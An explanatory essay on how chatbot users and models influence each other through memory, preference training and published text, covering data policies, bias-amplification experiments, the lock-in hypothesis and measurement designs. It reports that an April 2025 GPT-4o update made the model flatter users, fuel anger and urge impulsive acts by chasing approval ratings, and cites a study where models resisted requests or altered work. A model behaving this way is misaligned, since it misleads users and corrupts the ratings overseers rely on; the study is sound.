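A language model writes each reply from the conversation so far, so a user's remark can affect the next answer without any training. Memory features extend this effect to later conversations. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, for example, lists past conversations among the information the company uses to make its chatbot's answers more relevant. More than subject matter can carry over. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) found that the relationship a user had built with a model could lead it to resist later requests or alter the work it delivered. Other users are unaffected because the model itself has not changed. The equivalent in search autocomplete is ranking suggestions by one person's recent queries.

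Ratings and reactions change the model through *preference training*, which adjusts it towards responses that people, or models standing in for them, rate higher. These changes can come very quickly. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The company trains Tab on the suggestions that users accept and reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. For another model, Composer, Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards and produces a new version every five hours. ChatGPT has changed more slowly. In May 2025, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

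Code completion is the technology most similar to search autocomplete here, and its developers also track an acceptance rate, though they mean the share of suggestions that users accept for any reason. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new model and 20% more characters "accepted and retained". Counting what programmers keep is better than counting what they accept, because they can accept a bad suggestion and delete it a minute later.

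Companies can also train on the conversations themselves. A user's messages then have no effect on the model until the company finishes its next training run and releases the new version, which usually takes months. The messages may continue to affect later versions for years.

The route through the web is the slowest because someone has to publish the text before a developer can collect it. OpenAI says it uses publicly available information from the internet to develop its models. Some of that text now comes from AI, and it differs from human writing in substance as well as style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examined the reviews at a recent AI conference, 21% of which were AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave scores a full point higher on average and put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. In a separate writing experiment, heavy use of AI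 led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. Unlike the other routes, this one can carry one company's output into a competitor's model, and users can't prevent that through their account settings.

### What the companies collect

The main developers can all train on consumers' chats, but their defaults differ. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company may train on what individuals enter into ChatGPT unless they opt out. It does not train on data from business customers by default.

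In 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* let users of its Claude models choose whether the company could train on their chats. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, and after that date they had to choose before they could continue. Google controls this through a setting called Keep activity. When it is on, Google can use chats to improve its AI, and human reviewers read some of them, judge the responses and suggest better ones. The three companies also offer temporary or incognito chats that they do not use to train their general models.

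Someone who gives a thumbs-up may share much more than the rating. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire conversation with the rating for up to five years and may train on it. When the Keep activity setting is off, Google does not use a person's chats to improve its models unless the person submits feedback, which can include the last 24 hours of chats. People who rate replies may therefore be overrepresented in the training data, and they may not be typical users. These policies do not give the share of people who opt out.

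Opting out of training has a limited effect on chats a user has already had. In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic promises not to use earlier chats for future training once a user turns off the setting that allows it, but those chats stay in training runs already under way and in finished models. A chat can't be deleted from a trained model the way a search engine can delete an identifiable entry from its log, because the model has no separate entry for each conversation.

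### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

When OpenAI trains a model with reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and several *reward signals* score them on matters such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

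An example with invented numbers shows how small changes in weighting could lead a model to flatter users. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.6 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If approval makes up 45% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.655 to 0.625. At 55%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.675 to 0.645. A few adjustments that each add a little weight to approval can reverse the order without anyone deciding that flattery matters more than accuracy, and training then pushes the model steadily toward flattery.

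OpenAI has not published the real weights, and its two accounts differ slightly on what was new. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches its models, whereas the fuller account calls them an additional signal in this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had used ratings before and, with this update, made them a separate reward or gave them more weight.

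Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the good results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

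Those results were very unlikely to reveal the problem. The trial with users relied on thumbs ratings, preferences between responses and usage, so it partly measured the approval that the model had been trained to get. Autocomplete researchers make the same mistake when they test a program on suggestions that users selected from an earlier program's list.

OpenAI monitored usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

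User feedback therefore helped both cause and expose the problem. A person can enjoy a flattering reply, give it a thumbs-up, and still complain later that the chatbot flatters everyone. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them instead of improving their answers. Approval of a single reply is weak evidence that it was good, much as a click on a shocking autocomplete suggestion is weak evidence that it was useful.

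OpenAI responded that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, test for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release. Long-term satisfaction is a better signal only for users who tire of flattery rather than coming to prefer it. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review, summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic responses increased users' trust, preference and dependence while making them less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. If a model can raise its own ratings in this way, the ratings are no longer an independent check on it.

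The April case is good evidence for one part of the loop, that users' reactions change the model. It does not establish that ChatGPT made its users like agreeable answers, since they may have liked them long before they used a chatbot. OpenAI reported no measurements of users' opinions before and after the update, so the case is not evidence of a change in public belief, even though 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

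### A bias that passes from people to AI and back

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, traced a bias from people into an AI model and then to new people. They showed groups of 12 faces to 50 people for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

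The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers. It chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups. When they trained the same program on correct answers, it was 96% accurate and almost unbiased, so little of the bias came from the program itself.

Noise in the human answers explains most of the increase. If 53% of the answers are "sad" and the faces don't help predict which, a program that always answers "sad" will match 53% of them, while one that answers "sad" 53% of the time will match about half. Training therefore favors always answering "sad". Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the program on random answers with a 3-point lean towards "sad", and it labeled every group sad. When they used accurate answers with the same lean, the bias stayed at 3 points. Autocomplete does something similar when it ranks a query first on a narrow lead.

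In the last stage, new participants judged each group of faces, saw a partner's answer and could change their own. The researchers varied who the partner was and how they described it, with 50 participants in each version. The table shows how often participants answered "more sad" before they saw the partner's answer to that group.

| Partner | First block of trials | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| AI, described as AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
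| AI, described as a person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People, described as AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People, described as people | 51.5% on average | no clear rise |

Participants gave these answers before seeing their partner's, so they had learned the bias. Their bias depended on both the partner's answers and who they thought had given them. Human partners' answers leaned only slightly towards "sad", yet participants became more biased if they thought the answers came from an AI.

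In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. The task compared an accurate program with a biased one. The biased program, which overstated the figure by 25 points, raised people's own estimates by about 2 points after 30 trials. The accurate program reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The two programs influenced people about equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. The same loop can therefore spread accuracy if accurate information enters it.

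In a third experiment, the researchers used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants viewed these pictures three at a time for 1.5 seconds. They then picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32% before. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share fell slightly.

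The experiments were well controlled, and the comparison between human and AI partners is especially useful. But each experiment stopped once the bias had reached the new participants, and nobody trained another program on their answers. The results therefore don't show whether a second round would add as much bias as the first, or less. Glickman and Sharot also left open how long the learned bias lasts. Without a partner, people's slight lean towards "sad" disappeared with practice, from 52.2% in the first block to 49.2% in the later ones, so practice worked against the bias. And few people have a settled view on the average mood of 12 faces, so the task may exaggerate how easily an AI changes opinions that people care about.

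### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if the loop kept going. They use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant across a population and hard to dislodge, a much broader outcome than a suggestion keeping its place on an autocomplete list. They supported the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

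In the model, one AI and a group of users try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user gets a new, slightly inaccurate measurement in every round and reports an updated estimate to the AI. The AI combines the reports and sends back the result. Users treat the result as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the AI. They then report their new estimates, so the same measurement gets counted again each round.

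Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each user's report, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to the AI. One unit of evidence that goes into the AI comes back out of the group as

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

units. If this is 0.9, the repeats shrink each time and the original is counted at most ten times over. People become too confident, but new measurements still bring them to the right answer. If it is 1.1, the repeats grow by 10% with every round trip and eventually swamp anything new. Qiu and colleagues prove that above 1, the group has no chance of settling on the true value.

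Qiu and colleagues call this condition fairly weak, because with 100 users both weights only need to exceed 0.1. It is stronger than it sounds, because an AI that gives each of 100 users a weight of 0.1 is treating their reports as equivalent to ten fully reliable, independent sources. If the AI averaged the reports, each user's weight would be 0.01, and lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, meaning that people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups get larger, and that forces outside the model could prevent lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinions. The proof shows that a feedback loop can cause lock-in despite a steady supply of good evidence, but nobody has measured the two weights needed to tell whether real systems meet the condition.

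In the simulation, 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who read all their opinions and summarised them. On each of four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group ended up close to one extreme. In the run on Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, a divided group agreed almost completely after 200 rounds.

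The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert and gave them no new evidence, so some convergence was likely from the start. Language models also probably do not change their minds as people do. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared six models with 391 people in the UK who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The models took neutral positions too often, and changed their views more often than people but by smaller amounts. Such small, frequent shifts would let the views of a simulated crowd converge over 200 rounds.

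Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, kept the 2.5% most related to morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied these were on a scale from 0 (all identical) to 1 (all unrelated).

The researchers expected variety to fall over time, but it fell only among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. They also expected the trend to turn downwards whenever the site switched to a newer version of a model. On their main measure, it did so at all three switches they could test, though other measures gave mixed results for one of the GPT-3.5 switches. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for differences between individuals, variety fell after a switch on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically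 significant. The result on the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

A clear drop at each switch would show that a new version affects what people write, but not that there is a feedback loop. The drop could happen because the new version is better at certain tasks or handles certain subjects differently, and a version trained on no user data might have the same effect. To establish a loop, researchers would have to know that users' earlier conversations had changed the new version, and in what direction. The measure also tracks the subjects people raise, so it could drop when users write about fewer topics without changing their opinions. Qiu and colleagues describe the findings as early evidence and say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred.

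### Studies of more than one turn

Several 2026 papers follow a feedback loop further, but with simulated people or none. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) ran three rounds in which an AI's conclusion came back to it through up to three simulated people who added no evidence. The more confident the AI was, the more repeats it received. This is the double counting in Qiu and colleagues' model. Training the AI to give less weight to reports derived from earlier ones cut the resulting errors by 65% to 91%, depending on model and measure. The remedy requires knowing where each report came from, but chatbot users seldom mention that an opinion came from a chatbot.

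*EchoTrace* (2026) simulated product recommendations by language models. The key variable was how many of a user's recorded choices followed the AI's recommendations. When all of them did, an item the AI had suggested earlier became the most influential part of the record for 86–92% of users. When half were authentic, the figure fell to 45–65%, and the drift was generally weaker but did not stop.

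*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) shows theoretically that a relatively small amount of high-quality real data can stabilise a model otherwise trained on its own output. In a simple version, 10% of each training set is real data and the rest comes from the previous model. Each round then closes a tenth of the gap between the model and the real data, so the gap halves about every seven rounds, however large it was at the start.

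The real data must not change, though. If people's views have moved towards the model's, new human text will reflect that shift, and training on it will bring the model back to the shifted views instead of the original ones. In the search model, this corresponds to a loop that changes what people want as well as distorting the log.

Text that is certainly free of AI influence is also getting harder to find. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) trained a model on conference reviews and used it to write new ones. It then trained another model on a mix of these and the following year's official reviews, and later added one more step. The researchers avoid calling the official reviews "human" because some reviewers may have used AI without saying so.

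### Which parts of the loop have been measured

The table sets the quantities from the model of search suggestions beside their nearest counterparts in conversational AI.

| Search suggestions | Conversational AI | Measured so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted share | What people would ask or believe without the AI | Only in experiments |
| Acceptance rate | How often people adopt an answer they would not have reached alone | 33% of disagreements in the faces task |
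| Belief link (b) | How far people's later, unaided judgements move towards the AI's | Within one session |
| One query adds one to the log | How much ratings, chats and published text change the next model | No public figure |

People who saw no partner's answer also changed their minds 4% of the time. Subtracting this from the 33% leaves about 29 points, which is a reasonable estimate of acceptance for that task. This is far above the roughly 5% in the shopping trials, but it counts only cases in which the AI disagreed, and people lose nothing by changing an answer about faces.

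Estimates of the belief link vary even more. In the dot experiment, people moved about 8% of the way towards the biased program after 30 trials. In the face experiment, they moved about three-quarters of the way after 300. Neither figure can be used for b, because b applies only to changes that last until the system next learns from its users. That could be a minute later for a chatbot with memory, or a year later for a model trained on chats.

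The last row of the table shows the largest gap. If autocomplete simply counts queries, anyone can work out how a thousand extra searches will change its suggestions. The effect of conversations on a later AI model is harder to predict because the company decides how much a thumbs-up counts, which conversations to keep and how to mix them with other text. The GPT-4o update shows that a company can change those decisions from one version to the next. Outsiders could still measure a chatbot's effect on people, and Qiu and colleagues suggest doing so with a browser extension that alters the chatbot's replies for randomly chosen users. Measuring people's effect on the model would require a developer willing to train two versions, one with its users' recent ratings and chats and one without, and compare their answers.

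## What the search record predicts for conversational AI and where the comparison fails

Nobody has yet followed real users and a real chatbot through a complete feedback loop, so the search record is the best guide to what one would look like. It supports five predictions about conversational AI. For each one, the table gives a result that would support it and a result that would refute it.

| Prediction | Supporting result | Refuting result |
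|---|---|---|
| Defaults capture a share of choices | Randomly changing which option comes first changes what people ask or do next | People make the same choices whichever option comes first |
| Usage logs stop measuring independent demand | People who see no suggestions ask about different things | Both groups ask about the same things in the same proportions |
| Early leads persist without growing to total dominance | Systems that start with different suggestions still differ after learning from similar users, but the gap levels off | The gap soon closes, or one option takes almost everything |
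| Effects are largest where people know little | The same answer moves newcomers to a subject further than informed people | Informed people move just as far |
| Hiding an output leaves its cause in the data | The output returns when the company removes the filter | The output stays rare without the filter |

### Evidence so far

The shopping trials showed that suggestions capture a small share of choices, and some of that share can come from position alone. *Performative Power* (2022) cites an estimate of the effect of position for search ads, separate from ad quality. Ads in the second slot got clicks about 2.3% of the time, and moving an ad to the first slot added about half a percentage point, a gain of 21%. The raw gap between Bing's first and second suggestions was much larger. Ads and suggestions may work differently, but this fits the view that much of Bing's raw gap comes from better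 suggestions at the top.

Users of Cici, a chatbot from ByteDance, also tend to click the first of three suggested questions, as Yin, Wang and colleagues found in *From Clicks to Preference* (2025). To keep this habit out of the training data, they kept only clicks where the user had passed over an earlier suggestion. Skipping the first question and choosing the third is better evidence of a preference. But this method also discards every case in which the user clicked the first question because they preferred it.

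Written answers seem to direct choices too. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) used a consumer panel that records people's chats with five AI assistants and the web pages they visit. It examined answers that named a specific product at one of twenty large retailers, given to shoppers who had not visited that store in the past week. After 2.07% of these answers, the shopper visited the product's page within a day, compared with 0.02% in the same people's earlier weeks. On days when these shoppers opened any product page at the store, 44% saw a product from their own answer, while 1.5% saw one from someone else's answer to a similar request.

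The study is observational, and some shoppers may have described what they wanted so precisely that only a few products fit. It counts visits, not purchases. Iannelli and Ai also work for a vendor, Scrunch AI, and withheld the size of the panel. They suggest a better test, in which an assistant chooses at random among several suitable products and researchers see which ones people visit.

The data also show how chatbots can distort other companies' logs. When a shopper used a search engine in the half-hour before first visiting the store, the search included the name of the product in the chatbot's answer 28% of the time, compared with 1% in earlier weeks. Only 11% of visits after a recommendation came through the chatbot's link. The store and the search engine therefore record most of this activity as ordinary demand, and an autocomplete system that counts searches would treat the chatbot's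 recommendations as shoppers' own ideas. Google Flu Trends may have failed because Google changed its own search engine, and a forecaster today would also need to know what several chatbots were recommending.

Suggestions can affect how many people appear in a search log. In a 15-day test on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, better autocomplete raised the share of users who searched by 0.438%, according to *Personalized Query Auto-Completion for Long and Short-Term Interests with Adaptive Detoxification Generation* (2025).

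There is less evidence on whether early leads persist in chatbots. In the model of lock-in, a suggestion can keep its place for a long time without becoming dominant, and popular websites gained less from search engines than a simple feedback loop would predict. In a field experiment, the Washington Post randomly showed some of 37,561 readers an AI answer that cited up to five articles, placed above the usual search results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) concludes that AI search made collective attention more diverse and also raised the consumption of shared information. This is evidence against the simple prediction that written answers concentrate attention by sending everyone to the same few pages. However, the experiment compared readers with and without answers and did not test what happens when a system learns from its readers over several rounds.

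The prediction about knowledge comes mainly from the ranking experiments, where biased results shifted the opinions of Americans judging unfamiliar Australian politicians much more than those of Indian voters in the middle of an election. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) offers a partial parallel. It followed 1,712 people training for rated competitions who were active both before and after ChatGPT's release, and found no shift towards the practice pattern the researchers were looking for. This suggests that experienced people changed little. The study can't show whether beginners changed more, because newcomers' records from before the release were too short for the same analysis.

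When a search engine stops suggesting "scam" after a school's name, the old searches stay in its log. Similarly, when a chatbot company covers a fault with a filter or a system prompt, the fault stays in the model. When ChatGPT became sycophantic, OpenAI first changed the system prompt and then restored an earlier version of the model. Training can go further than a filter because it changes the model itself. ByteDance's engineers trained the chatbot Cici to suggest nothing in unsafe conversations, and it got this right in 90.5% of 200 test cases, up from 75.5%. The prediction that suppressed behaviour will return is therefore weaker for chatbots than for search. Nobody has published a test of whether such behaviour returns after more training on users' clicks.

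### How chatbots differ from search

In a query log, each lead belongs to one exact phrase, but a language model can keep rewording its suggestions, so no single phrase has to accumulate a lead. This weakens the prediction that early leads persist, at least for particular wordings, though a style could still persist. Yin and colleagues noticed that users preferred some phrasings to others with nearly the same meaning, and that a program trained on users' clicks could learn to favor a style without learning whether a question suited the conversation. Rewording also strengthens the prediction about hidden outputs, because a filter that blocks one sentence may miss a reworded version.

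Developers train models towards behaviour they have chosen as well as towards what is popular. Cici's training combined predicted user preferences with separate scores for variety, safety, length and other qualities. The engineers adjusted the balance by hand, giving more weight to any score that fell during training. In 100 test conversations, the finished system produced 80 more useful suggestions than the starting version. The gain was 44 without the predicted preferences and 62 without the variety score.

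This weakens the prediction about early leads, since a company can train against narrowing if it wants to, but it also makes the company's aims matter more. In an interview with S&P Global (2024), the AI search company Perplexity raised the possibility of letting a brand sponsor one of its suggested follow-up questions. A sponsored question could stay at the top without ever having been popular. Yin and colleagues welcome the feedback loop as a "virtuous cycle" in which better models generate better training data, but this is true only to the extent that clicks are evidence of good questions.

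Most chatbots change when a company releases a new version, whereas an autocomplete list based on counts can change after every search. The time between releases lets the company notice a problem before training on its effects, which weakens the prediction about early leads. But until the next release, everyone gets the same model with the same faults, so a lead can last for months even without feedback.

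New versions also strengthen the prediction about logs. ByteDance's program for predicting user preferences picked the suggestion that the user had clicked in about 68% of pairs collected four weeks after its training data, as accurate as when it was new. Accuracy fell to 59% when a further-trained version of the chatbot wrote the suggestions (guessing would score 50%). The change in the system affected the records far more than four weeks of change among users did. Accuracy may have fallen because the newer suggestions were all fairly good and users had no strong preference between them.

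Conversations are also private and individual. Outsiders can send test questions to a chatbot, much as auditors did with autocomplete, but they can't see the memories and past conversations that affect another user's answers. The prediction about early leads is stronger for individuals, since a chatbot with memory can keep returning to someone's first concerns, but weaker for the whole population, because different people will get stuck on different things. The chatbot may also have more personal information to draw on over time. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who used a chatbot for several sessions felt increasingly close to it and told it more about themselves, though the study could not establish that one caused the other.

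In the available records, people seldom question an assistant's answers, although being able to do so should weaken the influence of defaults. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 conversations about possible purchases. In 49 of them the user sent no further message about the purchase, and among the other 18 only one person rejected an option that the assistant had offered. Users who sent no further message did not necessarily agree with the assistant, since they may have compared products elsewhere or bought nothing.

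Pushing back may also have only a brief effect. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) estimated how people and chatbots influenced each other in conversations where false beliefs grew. The chatbot's influence on the person was detectable for nine steps, but the person's influence on the chatbot was detectable for only four. Such conversations are unusual, so ordinary users may have more success. People who already know something about a subject are best able to question an answer, which is another reason to expect larger effects among those who don't.

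Finally, several chatbots may have the same tendencies. In 2016, people suspicious of Google's suggestions could compare them with Yahoo's. Such comparisons are less useful if rival products learn from similar text or start from the same model. Cici and the Alibaba assistant that Liu and colleagues describe are both built on Qwen3-30B-A3B, although each company trains it further. Shared tendencies would strengthen the prediction about early leads, because switching chatbots would not help. They would also strengthen the prediction about logs, because researchers would have no unaffected product for comparison.

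### Withholding suggestions and recording chance

The most direct way to measure the effect of suggestions is to withhold them from randomly chosen users. Companies already run randomized experiments, but mostly to compare one set of suggestions with another. ByteDance tested each version of Cici's suggestions on 5% of its traffic for a week, and the best version got 34% more clicks than the original. Alibaba also tested its versions side by side on randomly chosen users. Every group in these tests saw suggestions, so researchers can't use the results to determine what people would have asked without them.

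The Washington Post experiment did have a group without AI answers, and it shows how easily random assignment can become uneven. The proportion of readers who got answers varied from day to day, and the two groups differed slightly before their first search. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the results.

A company can also learn from choosing at random which suggestions to display. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a 14-day trial with millions of users of the Qwen app, which suggests image edits. A model writes a list of candidates, and the app picks three at random to display. If the list has six candidates, each has a 50% chance of appearing. Researchers could compare cases where the app displayed "make the sky darker" with cases where that suggestion was on the list but not displayed. Only chance determines whether the suggestion appears, so any consistent difference in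 what users type later must come from displaying it. The published trial measured clicks, how often people kept the images and the length of conversations, but not what people typed next.

Recorded probabilities also allowed Baidu to reweight its old click records. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to write a certain list, a click on that list should count twice. Min and colleagues limited how far any weight could move from 1, which stops a few rare lists from dominating but leaves some of the old model's bias.

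Randomly assigning users to groups is not enough to measure how users affect the model, because companies usually pool the data from every group. If one group sees more long videos, the pooled records contain more long videos, and the other group's program learns to recommend them too. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) uses this example and proposes giving less weight to data that a program would probably not have collected itself.

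*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found signs of this leakage in a real test that promoted new content in some countries. People in countries outside the test engaged more with the promoted content if their country's tastes had previously overlapped with those of the test countries. One remedy is a *data-diverted experiment*, in which each group's program learns only from that group's users. Having less data makes both programs worse, especially the smaller group's, so the two groups should be the same size, with everyone else left out of the comparison. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) warns that complete separation is often infeasible.

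### Learning from new releases

Researchers without access to a company's systems can compare users before and after a new model appears. Qiu and colleagues did this with WildChat and found mixed evidence that new versions reduced the variety of what people wrote about. The main difficulty is that the users may change at the same time as the model.

Hicke and Tomlinson's *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. Across all users, simple look-ups fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, while research and writing became more common. Individuals changed much less. The complexity of their messages rose by 6–10%, about a third of the change across all users. Most of the overall trend came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones.

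A shift in average behaviour after a release may reflect new users joining rather than existing users changing. An early lead could also persist through habit, even if the system had learned nothing from its users. Hicke and Tomlinson looked at the purpose, subject and complexity of conversations, but a person's opinions can change while all three stay the same.

They also found that WildChat contains unusually many expert users and automated requests. Qiu and colleagues had removed nearly 98,000 conversations that looked automated. Their analysis of individual users avoided the problem of new arrivals, but it covered only the most active 1% of users, who are probably the least typical.

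Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The biggest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving the model to infer it. They suggest that users have learned how much the model can infer. That would be an effect of AI on how people write, but the prompts came from separate samples, so a change in who shares conversations could also explain the shift.

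Public comments have a similar weakness. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compared reviews of different versions of Character AI without tracking individual users. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) analysed Reddit posts around six model releases, and its findings held up with a moderately shorter period around each release. Both studies can show how people reacted to a new version, but not whether it changed their opinions about anything else.

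### Panels and access to chats

Researchers have to record both conversations and beliefs for the same people to connect the two. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes an Italian panel whose members each had four weekly conversations with one of four models, assigned at random, and answered questions about persuasion after each conversation. Random assignment lets researchers test whether one model is more persuasive than another. To measure the effect of discussing a subject with any chatbot, they need a different control group, such as the one in *DeliberationBench* (2026), which chatted about travel while other participants discussed a policy question.

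*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) collected 7,203 conversations in three sessions over four weeks. The conversations reduced belief in misinformation but did not give people a lasting ability to recognise it. The study is useful evidence on how long effects last, but four weeks is short compared with the time between many model releases. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade people with evidence.

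Records of ordinary use are more realistic, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that they are not designed to show whether a model's output changed behaviour. Researchers increasingly obtain these records by asking people to download and donate their chat histories. In Europe, users can demand a copy from the company under data protection law. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right and also let people donate their ratings of replies. Those ratings are especially valuable because they are one of the ways users influence the model.

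Some of these collections are now large. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gathered 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, so researchers can compare the products. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Neither collection shows what people would have asked without a chatbot.

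People who donate their chats may also differ from those who don't. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) began with 2,884 eligible ChatGPT users, of whom 767 completed the original study and donated their histories. The researchers later linked 425 of these histories to other records, about 15% of the eligible users. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no link between donors and their histories, which protects their privacy but makes it impossible to ask them about their beliefs six months later.

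European law may soon give researchers another source of data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the first chatbot to get this status. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that OpenAI must open platform data to researchers vetted by the authorities. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

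The access may be narrow. Vermeulen and Lemoine write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. Nobody yet knows whether researchers will be able to see how OpenAI selects and weights conversations for training. Without that information, they could study how ChatGPT affects users but not how users affect ChatGPT.

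### A design for measuring the whole loop

A company could measure the whole feedback loop on a low-stakes subject that many people have no firm view about, such as whether to replace a gas boiler with a heat pump.

1. For three months, the company randomly divides consenting users into three equal groups. When they ask about home heating, one group sees suggested questions that are mostly about the cost of installation, another sees ones mostly about savings on bills, and the third sees none. The same model answers everyone, with memory turned off.
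2. In the fourth month, nobody sees suggestions. The company records the questions that people type.
3. The company makes several copies of one model. It trains one copy on the fourth-month questions from the costs group and another on those from the savings group. It splits the group without suggestions in half and trains a copy on each half. All the copies get the same number of questions and the same training settings.
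4. Each copy writes suggestions for the same set of test conversations. The company then randomly assigns new users to the copies.

The main outcomes are the share of typed questions that are about costs, people's opinions of heat pumps, and the share of each copy's lists that put a question about costs first. Surveys at the start, after three months and after four months would measure opinions, mixing questions on heating with questions on other subjects. Only half of the users should get the surveys, in case the questions make people curious about heat pumps. The same measurements on the new users would show whether an effect had passed from one set of people to another through a model.

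Comparing the copies trained on the costs group and the savings group isolates the return path. Nobody saw suggestions in the fourth month, so apart from chance, these copies can differ only because the earlier suggestions had a lasting effect on people. The gap between the two halves of the third group shows how much copies may differ by chance.

Suppose that questions about costs come first in 80% of lists in the costs group and 20% in the savings group, a gap of 60 points. In the fourth month, 33% of typed questions in the costs group are about costs, compared with 30% in the savings group. The new copies then put costs first in 51% and 49% of their lists, a gap of 2 points. The ratio of the new gap to the original is about 0.03. At that rate, the gap would shrink to less than a tenth of a point in the next round and continue to shrink after that. If the ratio were above 1, the loop would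 amplify the gap, as in Qiu and colleagues' model.

The company could then repeat the training with questions from the first three months, including suggestions that people clicked. If 12 points returned this time, most of the feedback would come from a distorted log and only a little from people changing their minds, so cleaning the data would remove most of the problem.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the scale required. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 33%, each group would need nearly 4,000 people who asked about heating. Detecting a difference of one percentage point would take more than 30,000 per group. A large chatbot company could find that many people, but a panel of a few hundred donors would be too small.

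Outside researchers could try a smaller version with a browser extension like the one Qiu and colleagues propose, then train an openly available model on the volunteers' later questions. This would show whether changes in users can change a model, but not how strongly they affect a company's own model.
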